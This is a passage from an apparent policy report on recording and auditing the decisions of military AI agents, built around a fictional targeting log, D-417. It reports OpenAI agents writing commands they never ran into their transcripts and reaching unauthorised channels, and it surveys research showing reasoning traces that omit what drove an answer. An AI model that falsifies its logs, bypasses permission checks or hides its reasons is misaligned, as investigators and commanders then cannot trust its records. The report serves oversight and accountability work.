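Complete logs can also mislead. In another scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. Every log entry looks legitimate because a trusted agent did perform the action. An investigator would need to see both the agent's identity and who or what prompted it. In a third scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

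Several of the agencies' recommendations would fill gaps that the NIST controls leave to local choice:

- Developers should build logging in by default and keep unified audit logs of all interactions between agents.
- Logs should show which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, with tool results in a form that people can read.
- Agents should not delegate authority without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and there is a record of the chain of grants.
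- Operators should log changes to identities and privileges, and monitor the agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs.
- Independent monitoring systems should check agents' reports against system logs.

The second item would have preserved the image date in the launcher case, provided the database returned it. The last would help with a problem found in the OpenAI inquiry, where some transcripts listed commands that the system had not run.

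The agencies themselves raise a practical objection to recording this much. Long reasoning chains and large amounts of context produce enormous logs, much of them repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. Tools may also work outside the area that the operator monitors. The agencies recommend storage-efficient methods that keep "critical information", but leave each organisation to decide what is critical. A headquarters would find this hard to decide in advance, because a detail as routine as an image's date may turn out to be critical.

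The guide's broadest advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Less than two months after the guide was published, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which includes agents that help with targeting, a task that seems both risky and sensitive.

The guide is not entirely consistent. It describes safeguards for high-stakes actions, including human approval on top of agreement between several agents. The Pentagon could fairly cite these safeguards and add that a commander still decides. But the agencies also advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. The Pentagon advertises Agent Network for its speed, and a bad recommendation is reversible only until someone acts on it.

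### International and European law

The law of armed conflict contains no explicit duty to log what software does. But the Geneva Conventions of 1949 oblige states to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches, such as wilful killing, and to bring them before the courts. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the United States has not joined, also requires commanders to report breaches and, where appropriate, to act against those responsible. States need evidence to do this, and investigators cannot question an agent as they would a staff officer. A state that uses agents in targeting without keeping logs may therefore be unable to investigate properly. This is an inference from a general duty, and lawyers could disagree about how much recording that duty requires.

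UN work on autonomous weapons has so far produced broad principles. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which calls for accountability through "a responsible chain of human command and control". The principles are not binding and do not mention logs. A US-led political declaration of 2023, also non-binding, is slightly closer to a logging requirement because it calls for documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit. Like the Pentagon's "traceable" principle, this provision concerns how developers make a system.

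The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. But the act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" may matter in practice, because a company that sells the same agent platform to an army and a border agency might still have to build the logging function for the border agency. The army could then switch logging on, although the act would not require it to.

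### What the GAO found

The GAO review is the best public evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its own AI policies, though it was not specifically about logs. The auditors asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post, lists the respondents as the five armed services under the department, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Their projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

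Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four said that no requirements for their project matched the responsible-AI tenets. Six had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four had not. The answers on governance were better. Nine components had set up oversight bodies or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities.

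The "don't know" answers are somewhat forgivable because KJZZ reports that some of the projects were at an early stage. But logging has to be part of a system's design, and a team that does not yet know whether anyone will watch the outputs has probably not decided what to store. The seven positive answers are also limited evidence, because they are statements of intent and someone can watch a system's outputs without keeping a record that would stand up in an inquiry.

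Ten projects are also a small sample. The department had reported 378 by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher, so GAO does not generalise from its results. The survey ended before GenAI.mil opened and nearly a year before the Agent Network announcement, so it provides little evidence about the agents that the Pentagon has since introduced on a large scale.

Some answers suggest practical obstacles. According to Bot Mutiny, the Air Force complained that vendors were not transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models, and the Marine Corps said that responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified networks. If so, even a willing project team might struggle to make its data sources auditable, and teams working on the systems closest to real targeting would have the least help.

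The central office had few people to give that help. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In April, four years after the department issued its plan, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which covers most of the survey period. Four components told GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they ran into during that gap.

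GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staffing needs, and the Pentagon agreed with both by email. It had done neither by October 22, only eight days after publication. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to define who is responsible for what in its AI work. Representative Don Bacon had made the same complaint at a hearing in May 2025, and in September 2026 three Democratic senators wrote that the push to adopt AI could be outpacing its governance. Hegseth had already said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

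## What must be recorded so that an agent's decision can be reconstructed?

The rules leave most of the choice to each organisation, so the engineer who sets up an agent's log has to decide what to record. The best guide is the questions an investigator would ask afterwards, and a single bad decision raises most of them.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tracks the status of units across a theatre of operations and proposes new tasks for them without being asked. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another removes the unit that screens the main attack (watches its flank and warns of an approaching enemy) one hour before the attack begins. A common testing method would put both proposals in the same class and test only one. Likewise, if the log records each proposal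 only as "unit reassignment, approved", nobody reading it later could tell the harmless move from the dangerous one.

### A sample log

The published scenario ends with the proposal. Suppose the staff then approve it in these fictional circumstances. The attack was due at 03:00, and B Company was to screen its eastern flank until 04:00. At 23:30 the previous evening, the commander postponed the attack to 05:00, but nobody corrected the unit status database until 04:20. At 03:50 the guard on a supply route called Amber withdrew, and the agent looked for a replacement. The standing order in entry 1 has its own number, and all the other entries below carry the decision number D-417.

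| Field | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Order** | 18:10, day before | Operations officer: "Keep Route Amber guarded. Propose moves as units become free." |
| **2. Identity and authority** | 03:51:02 | The allocation agent acts for the operations officer and may read unit data and propose moves until 06:00. Its search sub-agent may only read. |
| **3. Model and settings** | 03:51:02 | Model version 3.2, instructions version 14, temperature (randomness setting) 0.2 |
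| **4. Memory** | 03:51:05 | "East flank needs no screen after 04:00." The agent wrote this at 20:15 as an inference from the first attack timetable. |
| **5. Tool call** | 03:51:20 | The sub-agent searches the unit status database for units free by 04:00 and within 30 minutes of Route Amber. Two results. |
| **6. Data retrieved** | 03:51:21 | B Company: free from 04:00, 12 minutes away, last update 19:40 the day before. Engineer platoon: free now, 25 minutes away. Hash of the full reply. |
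| **7. Options** | 03:52:40 | (a) B Company, recommended as the fastest. (b) Engineer platoon. (c) Leave the route unguarded until 06:00. |
| **8. Permission check** | 03:52:41 | Rule 12, moving a free unit: the watch officer may approve. Status used in the check: free. |
| **9. Display** | 03:54:10 | "Move B Company to Route Amber at 04:00. Unit free. Arrives 04:12." Second of two items, details panel closed. |
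| **10. Approval** | 03:54:31 | The watch officer approves. |
| **11. Execution** | 03:55 to 04:12 | Headquarters sends the order at 03:55:02. B Company's radio receives it at 03:55:40. The company leaves at 04:00 and arrives at 04:12. |
| **12. Outcome** | 05:25 | The attacking force reports fire from its eastern flank. |

With all twelve entries, an investigator can follow the error from start to finish. The old timetable was still in the database and in the agent's memory, so the agent treated B Company as free. The permission check then applied the rule for free units, and the watch officer saw a screen that listed the company as free.

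### Removing one field at a time

Unless the log includes the order, nobody can tell whether the agent went beyond its task. The operations officer asked for moves to keep Route Amber guarded, although presumably not at the expense of the attack. This was a standing order, so an investigator searching for a request sent at 03:50 would find nothing. The log should contain the order's exact wording, because agents often pass on a paraphrase.

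The second entry records on whose behalf the agent acted. If the log named only the last caller, it would show that a sub-agent read a database, but not that it did so for the operations officer. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call this an attribution gap, meaning that the call has a valid credential but nobody can connect it with a task that a human authorised. They cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The survey was not about armed forces, whose figure could be better or worse.

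Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives a rule for how much authority the last agent in a delegation chain should have. If $K_0$ is the set of permissions at the first link, $K_1$ the set at the second, and so on, the last agent has only the unexpired permissions that appear in every set:

$$K^* = K_0 \cap K_1 \cap \dots \cap K_n$$

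The operations officer may read data, propose moves and give orders. The allocation agent may read and propose, and the sub-agent may only read, so the only permission all three share is reading. If the log recorded an order sent by the sub-agent, an investigator would know that a control had failed. To apply the rule, the investigator needs each party's permissions as they stood at 03:51, because an administrator may have changed them since.

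Engineers need a record of the model version, instructions and settings to rebuild the agent for testing. The name of the model that the software requested may not identify the exact version. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for software traces, has separate fields for the requested model and the model that answered. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives "gpt-4" as an example of the former and the more specific "gpt-4-0613" as an example of the latter. Even an exact copy may behave differently on a second run, but engineers could run it a few hundred times and see how often it proposes moving the screen, which would help them tell whether the original proposal was a rare result or a common one.

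The retrieved data matter most in this case. Suppose the log recorded which database the agent queried but not the reply. An investigator who opened the database at 09:00 would find the corrected entry, which shows B Company busy until after the attack, and would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

Without the memory entry, it would be hard to understand why the agent did not check the attack timetable before moving a screening unit. The note from 20:15 offers an explanation, since the agent had already concluded that the flank would need no screen. Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem in a naval scenario, where an agent passes observations and its own inferences to the next watch without distinguishing between them. The memory entry in D-417 does distinguish them, so a reader can see that the note was the agent's own conclusion, drawn from the first timetable before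 the commander postponed the attack. Memory can also change an agent's behaviour without any change in software version, and configuration records alone would not show this.

The arguments of a tool call show what the agent asked for. Suppose a sub-agent searches a database for reserve units within 30 minutes of a route, and C Company, which is in reserve 35 minutes away, is missing from the results. From the results alone, an investigator could not tell whether the 30-minute limit had excluded the company or the database had its status wrong.

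If the log held only the recommendation, the agent would seem to have found only one solution. The list of options shows that the engineer platoon could have guarded the route a little later, with the screen still in place. Software can save this list reliably if the agent has to submit its options in a fixed format before recommending one. Otherwise the options may appear only in the agent's reasoning text, which may be unreliable for other reasons.

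For the permission check, the log must record why a rule did or did not apply, as well as the result "allowed". At this headquarters, a stricter rule, number 13, requires the operations officer to approve any move of a unit assigned to the main attack. The software did not apply it because it read the company's status as free. Without that detail, the rules would appear to let a watch officer remove the main attack's screen. Tallam argues that anyone should be able to rerun a recorded check and get the same result. But in Tallam's algorithm, the result also depends on the state of the session, such as whether the agent has already read confidential material. The proposed record has no field for that state, so a rerun may give a different result unless the software saves it as well.

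The screen showed neither the age of the data nor any mention of the attack, so the watch officer did not overlook a warning there. Without the display entry, an investigator would know what the agent had found and might wrongly assume that the officer knew it too. The software should save the text or image as it appeared, because a later version may lay out the same data differently.

The approval entry shows that a person released the order, rather than a timer or a default setting. It also identifies the officer and gives the time of approval, 21 seconds after the item appeared. It is harder to tell whether the officer made a real decision in that time.

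Without the execution entry, nobody could be sure that B Company moved because of this order, since it might have received another by voice. Without the outcome, an investigator might never connect the fire at 05:25 with a decision about a supply route. A different unit reports the fire, an hour and a half after the approval, so somebody has to add the number D-417 to that report. Even then, the log shows only that the screen was absent when the fire began, not that B Company would have prevented it.

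### Why the agent should not write its own log

The software around the agent should make the record during the run. An account written by the agent afterward would be another model output and could repeat the mistake under investigation. For example, an agent that wrongly believed B Company was free would report that it had moved a free unit.

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a way to do this without changing the agent's own code. When the program starts, it replaces each of the agent's functions with a wrapper that looks the same from outside. A database search then goes through these steps:

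1. The wrapper creates an identifier for the call, or passes on an existing one.
2. It saves a "start" entry with the function's name, a summary of the arguments and the time.
3. It runs the original function.
4. It saves a "complete" entry with the duration and a summary of the result, or an "error" entry if the function failed.
5. It returns the result to the agent. If a model has marked off part of its output as reasoning, the wrapper removes that part and saves it separately.

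If the system crashes during the search, the start entry remains without a matching end, which at least shows where the run broke off.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes a similar "action audit trail" with entries before an action, after it and on error. Yu says logging in current agent frameworks is inconsistent because the code for it is scattered across the program. Adding the logging through an external wrapper makes it harder for a programmer to forget to log one tool. Yu also wants the trail to include each call's parameters, the request that triggered it and the reasoning behind it. But the sample "before" entry saves only the time, session, function name and stage. If an engineer copied it for D-417, the log would show that a search took place at 03:51:20 but would not include the 30-minute limit.

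The summaries in AgentTrace cause a similar problem. "Two units found" is a fair summary of the database's reply, but it omits the 19:40 update, which is the first sign of the error. To preserve evidence, the software should save the full text of whatever the agent read before it made a recommendation.

A wrapper that runs inside the same program as the agent is also vulnerable, because an agent that can write and execute code might alter the wrapper or reach the database by another route. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got false commands into their transcripts. Surapani and colleagues report that the cybersecurity centre at NIST has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. As a precaution, the unit status database can keep its own list of queries on a machine that the agent cannot reach, and an investigator can compare it with the wrapper's log.

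Engineers must also decide what happens when logging fails. In AgentTrace, a logging failure never stops the agent. That is sensible for most civilian software, but a military agent could then recommend a troop movement and leave no record of how it reached that recommendation. If logging failures did stop the agent, a full disk could halt planning during a battle. A headquarters could compromise by letting the agent keep searching but withholding its proposals from the approval screen until logging works again. The commander would need a way to override the block, and the override would need its own log entry.

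### Joining entries from different systems

The twelve entries come from at least five places: the order system, the agent platform, the database, the watch officer's screen and B Company's radio. An investigator can collect them by a shared number, which the first system creates and each later system copies into its own entries and passes on. Each entry also needs its own number and the number of the entry that caused it. These links arrange the entries for D-417 in a tree, where the database reply belongs to the search and the search belongs to the allocation agent's run. The standing order keeps a separate number because it may lead to dozens of decisions.

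Each link can also be labeled with the relationship it represents. Surapani and colleagues recommend PROV-DM, a vocabulary from the web standards body W3C, with relations such as "used", "was derived from" and "acted on behalf of". In D-417, the recommendation was derived from the database reply and the memory note. The sub-agent acted on behalf of the allocation agent, which acted on behalf of the operations officer. Following these links recovers the delegation chain. The drawback is that the records can get large, because one workflow may involve dozens of calls and thousands of documents.

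One remedy Surapani and colleagues mention is to keep full links for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. This could have gone wrong in D-417, where the software mistook B Company for a free unit and would have classed the move as routine. It would then have kept only a summary of the decision that most needed explaining.

The identifier is easiest to lose when people take over. If the watch officer had telephoned the order to B Company, the order would have kept its number only if the officer read the number aloud and someone at the other end wrote it down. Without a number, an investigator has to match entries by time, which works only if the clocks agree.

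Suppose the database's clock ran 40 minutes slow. The correction at 04:20 would be logged as 03:40, eleven minutes before the search, and the agent would appear to have received the correct status and ignored it. Recording every time in the same time zone does not help if the clock is wrong. Each system should regularly check its clock against a common source, such as GPS or a headquarters time server, and log the difference. Clocks that rely on GPS drift uncorrected when it is jammed. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day, so after a week without a check it may be 12 seconds out. An error of that size could matter when an officer approves an item in 21 seconds. The links between entries still show some of the order of events when clocks are wrong, because a reply cannot come before its query.

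Some inputs are too large to copy into every log entry. A full database reply might cover thousands of units, and an agent that searches imagery may read gigabytes. The software can store such an input once and log only its hash and the location of the stored copy. An investigator can later recompute the hash from that copy, and if it matches the logged hash, the copy is the input that the agent received.

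But a hash cannot recreate the data. If the database kept only current values, the hash in entry 6 would show that today's table differs from the one the agent read, but not how. Somebody must therefore keep the original data as well, which makes storage more expensive. A hash also does little to hide an input that has few possible values. If a classified field can hold only "free" or "busy", anyone can compute both hashes and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the input before hashing it prevents this, provided the owner keeps the value secret until an inquiry needs it.

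### Published formats compared

Several groups have published formats for agent logs, all of them for civilian use. Two start from authority and two from the everyday work of running software, so they differ in what they cover:

| Question about D-417 | Tallam | Surapani and colleagues | AlSayyad and colleagues | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through whom did authority pass? | Full chain | Full chain | Only which call led to which | Agent's identity, no chain |
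| Which model and settings? | No | No | Model name | Yes, in detail |
| What did the agent read? | No | Tool outputs | Summaries | Source's identity; full text optional |
| Which permission rule applied? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Did a person approve? | Only whether the check called for a person | Yes | No | No |
| What was on the person's screen? | No | No | No | No |

None of the four has a field for the display. This is understandable, since the approval screen usually belongs to a different program from the agent, but a military log would have to record both the display and what happened on the ground. Tallam includes a "realization status", but this covers whether the network, identity, device and data systems carried out a decision, so an investigator could not learn from it whether B Company left its position.

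Tallam's main principle is that audit should mean producing evidence. Each decision has one evidence record with a fixed structure, and every system that helps carry out the decision adds its result to that record. A cryptographic seal lets a reader detect later changes, and an auditor should be able to draw sound conclusions even if some records are missing. For D-417, a single file would replace the scattered entries. That seems unlikely to work completely in a real headquarters, because orders also travel by voice and some systems are on separate classified networks.

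Surapani and colleagues come closest to the full list of fields. They recommend recording the original task, the tool inputs and outputs, and the state of the delegation chain at each call. For the permission check, they include the rule that matched, the risk score and the approval status. An investigator with these records could establish who authorised B Company's move, but could not rebuild the agent that proposed it, because the list does not include the model version.

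OpenTelemetry has the opposite strengths. Its agent format has fields for the agent's version, model, temperature and random seed, but only the type of operation and the provider of the AI service are compulsory in every record of an agent run. The agent's instructions and the messages it received are "Opt-In", presumably because they can be long or private. A headquarters could therefore follow the format and keep almost nothing about D-417 except that an agent ran at 03:51. Buyers of a product that "supports OpenTelemetry" would need to ask which optional fields are switched on.

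The format is also changing quickly. The agent rules extend OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which cover single model calls, and both have the status "Development". According to the database company Greptime (2026), every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the AI fields. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.40 added a record type for data retrieval. The fields have since moved to a separate collection (OpenTelemetry, *Gen AI*). Existing tools are supposed to keep producing their old version by default, so two systems in the same headquarters may use different names for the same thing. Each log should therefore include the version it follows, or an investigator may misread it years later.

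There is little evidence that any of these formats would work in an inquiry. Tallam tested the core of the permission system but not a complete system with a live agent. AlSayyad and colleagues describe their software's overhead as low but report no measurements. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and call their requirements a proposal. A headquarters would do best to combine the authority fields from Tallam or Surapani with OpenTelemetry's technical fields, and add the display and the outcome. It should then test the result by asking an outsider to explain a staged mistake from the log alone.

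### Coalition hand-offs

In a coalition, the record of one decision may belong to several countries. Richard and colleagues describe an alliance in which each nation runs its own agents under its own rules of engagement, classification system and chain of approval. These agents report in ordinary sentences rather than fixed data fields, and a coalition agent combines their reports for joint decisions.

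Suppose B Company belongs to an ally, whose agent writes, "B Company is free from 04:00." The coalition log contains that sentence, but the 19:40 update is in a national database that the coalition cannot open. An investigator at coalition headquarters could show that the coalition's agent relied on the ally's report, but could not find out why the report was wrong. The ally could see its own stale entry but might not know anybody had acted on it.

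When an ally's agent sends a message to the coalition, the sender and the receiver should each save the exact message, with a shared decision number and the time by their own clocks. The message should also give the age and source of its main facts in fixed fields, since a one-sentence summary easily drops them. If the ally will not release the underlying record, it can send a hash of the record combined with a secret random value. If the two governments later agree to an inquiry, the ally can produce the record and the value, and the coalition can check that this is the record the agent used at the time.

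The log of the hand-off should also show who approved the connection between the ally's agents and their new partners, and which national limits applied to B Company. When a nation joins the coalition, its agents begin to exchange information with new partners, and Richard and colleagues warn that this can happen without a decision by any national authority. It is then less clear which country is answerable for what. If the ally's rules barred the company from guarding supply routes, for example, the coalition's permission check should have applied that rule.

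Surapani and colleagues describe methods in which each agent adds a signed entry when it passes work on. An ally with the right public key can check the signatures without contacting the sender's network. Some formats also let the sender reveal certain fields and withhold others, which suits partners with different classification rules. But when each organisation verifies only its own part, somebody still has to assemble the whole chain, which their review lists as an unsolved problem.

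If a government refuses to hand over its logs, the remaining records can still set limits on what happened. Tallam defines this formally. From an incomplete set of records $E'$, an investigator should be able to work out a set of possible actions, $Rec(E')$, that includes everything the agents really did. With a larger set of records $E''$, the possibilities stay the same or shrink:

$$E' \subseteq E'' \;\Rightarrow\; Rec(E'') \subseteq Rec(E')$$

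In D-417, the coalition's permission records alone would show that its agent could read data and propose moves but could not give orders. The database's list of queries would narrow down what the agent had read. This reasoning holds only if the agents could not bypass the permission checks, and OpenAI's agents did find unauthorised channels.

### Units that lose their connection

Suppose B Company's radio link fails at 03:57, after the order has arrived. At 03:58 the company commander types, "Still screening main attack. Confirm move?" The message never leaves the vehicle. When no answer comes, the company obeys the order. In headquarters' log, the company would appear to have left without objecting, and only a copy of the message stored on the vehicle could show otherwise.

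A forward system should therefore save each entry locally before trying to send it. The software built by AlSayyad and colleagues falls back to local files when it cannot reach the remote server. However, it normally sends records of database queries and other outside contacts only to the server, and their paper is inconsistent about whether the fallback covers these records. The software has an option to keep a local copy of everything, which a military unit should switch on because the queries show what the agent knew.

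If the vehicle numbers its log entries in order, headquarters can see which ones are missing. For example, if headquarters holds entries 1 to 212 and receives entry 260 when the link returns, it is missing entries 213 to 259. The vehicle should keep those 47 entries until headquarters confirms that it has them. Each late entry needs both its original time and its arrival time, and the vehicle should log how far its clock had drifted. If the vehicle can still send a few short messages during the outage, it can also send hashes of its local log, which make later changes to the log easier to detect.

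A cut-off agent also works with old rules and old data. If headquarters tightens a permission at 04:30, an agent on the vehicle will keep applying the earlier version. The log has to include the version number, or a reviewer may accuse the unit of breaking a rule it never received. Tallam would forbid permissions without an end date and have a controller renew them at intervals and record each renewal. But an agent whose authority ends at 06:00 cannot get a renewal if the link stays down until 06:30. The commander has to decide beforehand whether such an agent should stop or continue with fewer permissions, and the log should include that decision.

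If the vehicle is destroyed, its local entries are probably gone. Headquarters would still have the order, the permissions it had granted and everything up to entry 212. An investigator could work out what the agent on board had been allowed to do, but could not learn that the company commander had questioned the move.

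## Can the records show why the agent acted and whether a person decided?

An investigator with all twelve entries for D-417 would still have to work out why the agent recommended B Company and whether the watch officer considered the recommendation or just clicked to approve it. The agent's written reasoning and the officer's approval seem to answer these questions most directly, but neither is reliable alone.

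### How far to trust the written reasoning

Before answering, a model writes its chain of thought, or reasoning trace, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the text before it, so the trace can affect the answer. But the neural network that computes each token can also use information that never appears in the trace. In D-417, the trace might read, "B Company is free and closest, so it should move." Those could be the real reasons. But the agent may instead have chosen B Company because of the old memory note about the eastern flank, and would have done so whatever the travel times.

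Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's reasoning trace reveals what influenced its answer. In Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer than the others, so a longer trace is not necessarily more trustworthy.

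Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Over 41,832 runs, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed and the judging was more lenient. A second way of judging the same answers gave an overall rate of 82.6%, so these percentages depend heavily on how the answers are judged. Some switches may also have happened by chance, because Young ran each question only once without a hint.

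The differences between kinds of hint are more useful for a headquarters. When the hint was that the model had already chosen an answer in an earlier conversation, the model mentioned it in its reasoning only 35.5% of the time. This is similar to D-417, where the memory note was the agent's own earlier conclusion. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9%. The military equivalent might be a prompt that reveals which option the general prefers. Whether these results carry over from exam questions to military planning is unknown.

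Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which users normally read. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A log should therefore keep the reasoning text, though imperfect. An investigator with only the summary on the watch officer's screen would probably miss even more.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports the same problem on ordinary questions, without planted hints. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) describes a test closer to an operational decision, in which models could halt a deployment. The models' stated reasons left out some factors that changed their decisions and stressed others that hardly mattered. At one stage, 92% to 100% of the reasons appealed to expected value, so they could not be used to distinguish models that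 behaved differently. A log would have the same defect if it gave "fastest option" as the reason for every recommendation.

There is also good evidence that explanations carry real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and for an explanation of each. Other models then predicted the first model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. If $A$ is the accuracy of these predictions, the gain is

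$$NSG = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 0.09/0.30, or 30%, of the errors. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model, and the result held for both reasoning traces and explanations written for users. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all the predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men, citing a principle of "not taking active measures", but swerved when the researchers swapped the genders.

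An average gain of this size would help an engineer who wants to know how an agent generally behaves. It is less useful to an investigator who has to explain one decision and cannot tell whether the explanation for that decision is one of the misleading ones.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways in which a model's readable reasoning can mislead. First, the model may have settled on its answer before writing a justification, which researchers test for with planted hints. Second, the model may need to write the text to reach its answer, even though the words do not reflect its computation. To test for this, researchers alter or delete parts of the text and see whether performance drops as expected. Third, the exact choice of words may carry information that a reader cannot see, which researchers test for by paraphrasing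 the text. No leading developer publishes results for all of these tests, but a defence ministry could ask for them before buying a model.

The problem may be getting worse. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released that September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models can also do more without writing anything down. Gould and Ward (2026) estimate in *Think Fast* that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 can answer about half of the questions that take a person just over three minutes, and that the length of question models can handle this way has doubled roughly every year. Choosing between B Company and the engineer platoon may well be that easy. If so, the logged reasoning could have played little part in the choice.

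An investigator should therefore treat the reasoning as Fogarty treated the statements of the Vincennes crew, and check it against the other records.

### Running the decision again

Replay is a more direct way to look for causes. Engineers run the agent again on the recorded inputs with one of them changed. For D-417, they would:

1. load the recorded model version, instructions, settings and memory;
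2. supply the database reply from the log, because the live database has changed;
3. run the agent several hundred times and count how often it does the thing in question;
4. change one input, such as the memory note, and repeat the runs;
5. compare the two counts.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to agents that search for documents. The researchers delete one of the ten documents an agent found at a given step, keep the logged steps before it, and let the agent continue from there. They do this for every document at every search step. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of such methods, writes the effect of an event $e_i$ in a run $\tau$ as

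$$\Delta U(e_i) = U(\tau) - U(\tau[e_i \rightarrow \varnothing])$$

where $U$ scores the outcome and the second term is the score after removing the event.

Suppose the investigator wants to know why the agent did not check the attack timetable before recommending B Company. The score is the percentage of runs in which it does check. The figures are invented, with 300 runs in each row:

| Inputs | Runs in which the agent checks the timetable |
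|---|---|
| As logged | 10% |
| Memory note removed | 12% |
| Unit status marked "unconfirmed" | 13% |
| Both changes | 85% |

With 300 runs, a difference of less than about five points could be chance. Either the note or the status was enough to stop the agent from checking, so someone who made only one change at a time would conclude that neither mattered. One method in the survey handles such overlaps with Shapley values, which average each change's effect over every order in which the changes could be made. Here, removing the note accounts for (2 + 72)/2 = 37 points of the increase and marking the status accounts for (3 + 73)/2 = 38, which add up to the full 75.

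Replay shows how this version of the agent tends to behave, but cannot prove what happened inside the model at 03:52. It also becomes harder if a changed input leads the agent to send a new query, because the log contains no reply to it and the engineers need a copy of the whole database as it stood that night.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Replay is harder because an unchanged run usually does not give the same result every time. The software picks each token partly at random from the model's list of likely ones, and the temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the likeliest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the output of commercial services still varies at temperature 0, even though the software then always picks the likeliest token and should give repeatable output.

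The cause is rounding. A computer that works out $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears when it is added to such a large number, but it gets 0.1 from $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the calculations. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that the lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model and got 80 different outputs, which matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics processors also matter, especially in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of thought. The sample log for D-417 records neither the server load nor the hardware.

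Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much whole agent runs vary. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1.0, producing 1,140 traces. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools used, but only 0.69 for the arguments sent to those tools. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. The final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time.

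Yagubyan found that differences in arguments did not predict failure, since many were just different spellings or date formats. That may not hold in a headquarters, where one run might search for units within 30 minutes of Route Amber and another within 40, and only the second may find C Company, 35 minutes away. Vague requests also made the arguments less consistent (0.52, against 0.72 for clear requests), and "Keep Route Amber guarded" is fairly vague.

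Variation between runs can look much smaller in overall scores. *MemCode* (2026) repeated a memory test six times at temperature 0, and the totals stayed within 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions out of 1,540. A stable total is reassuring for someone comparing products, but it can hide individual answers that change from run to run, and an inquiry is about one answer. In multi-agent systems, this variation can also hide the effect an engineer is looking for. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which seven of ten recent methods for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the variation between runs. They also point out that two staffs could give a planning agent the same problem and get different plans, even if neither made a mistake.

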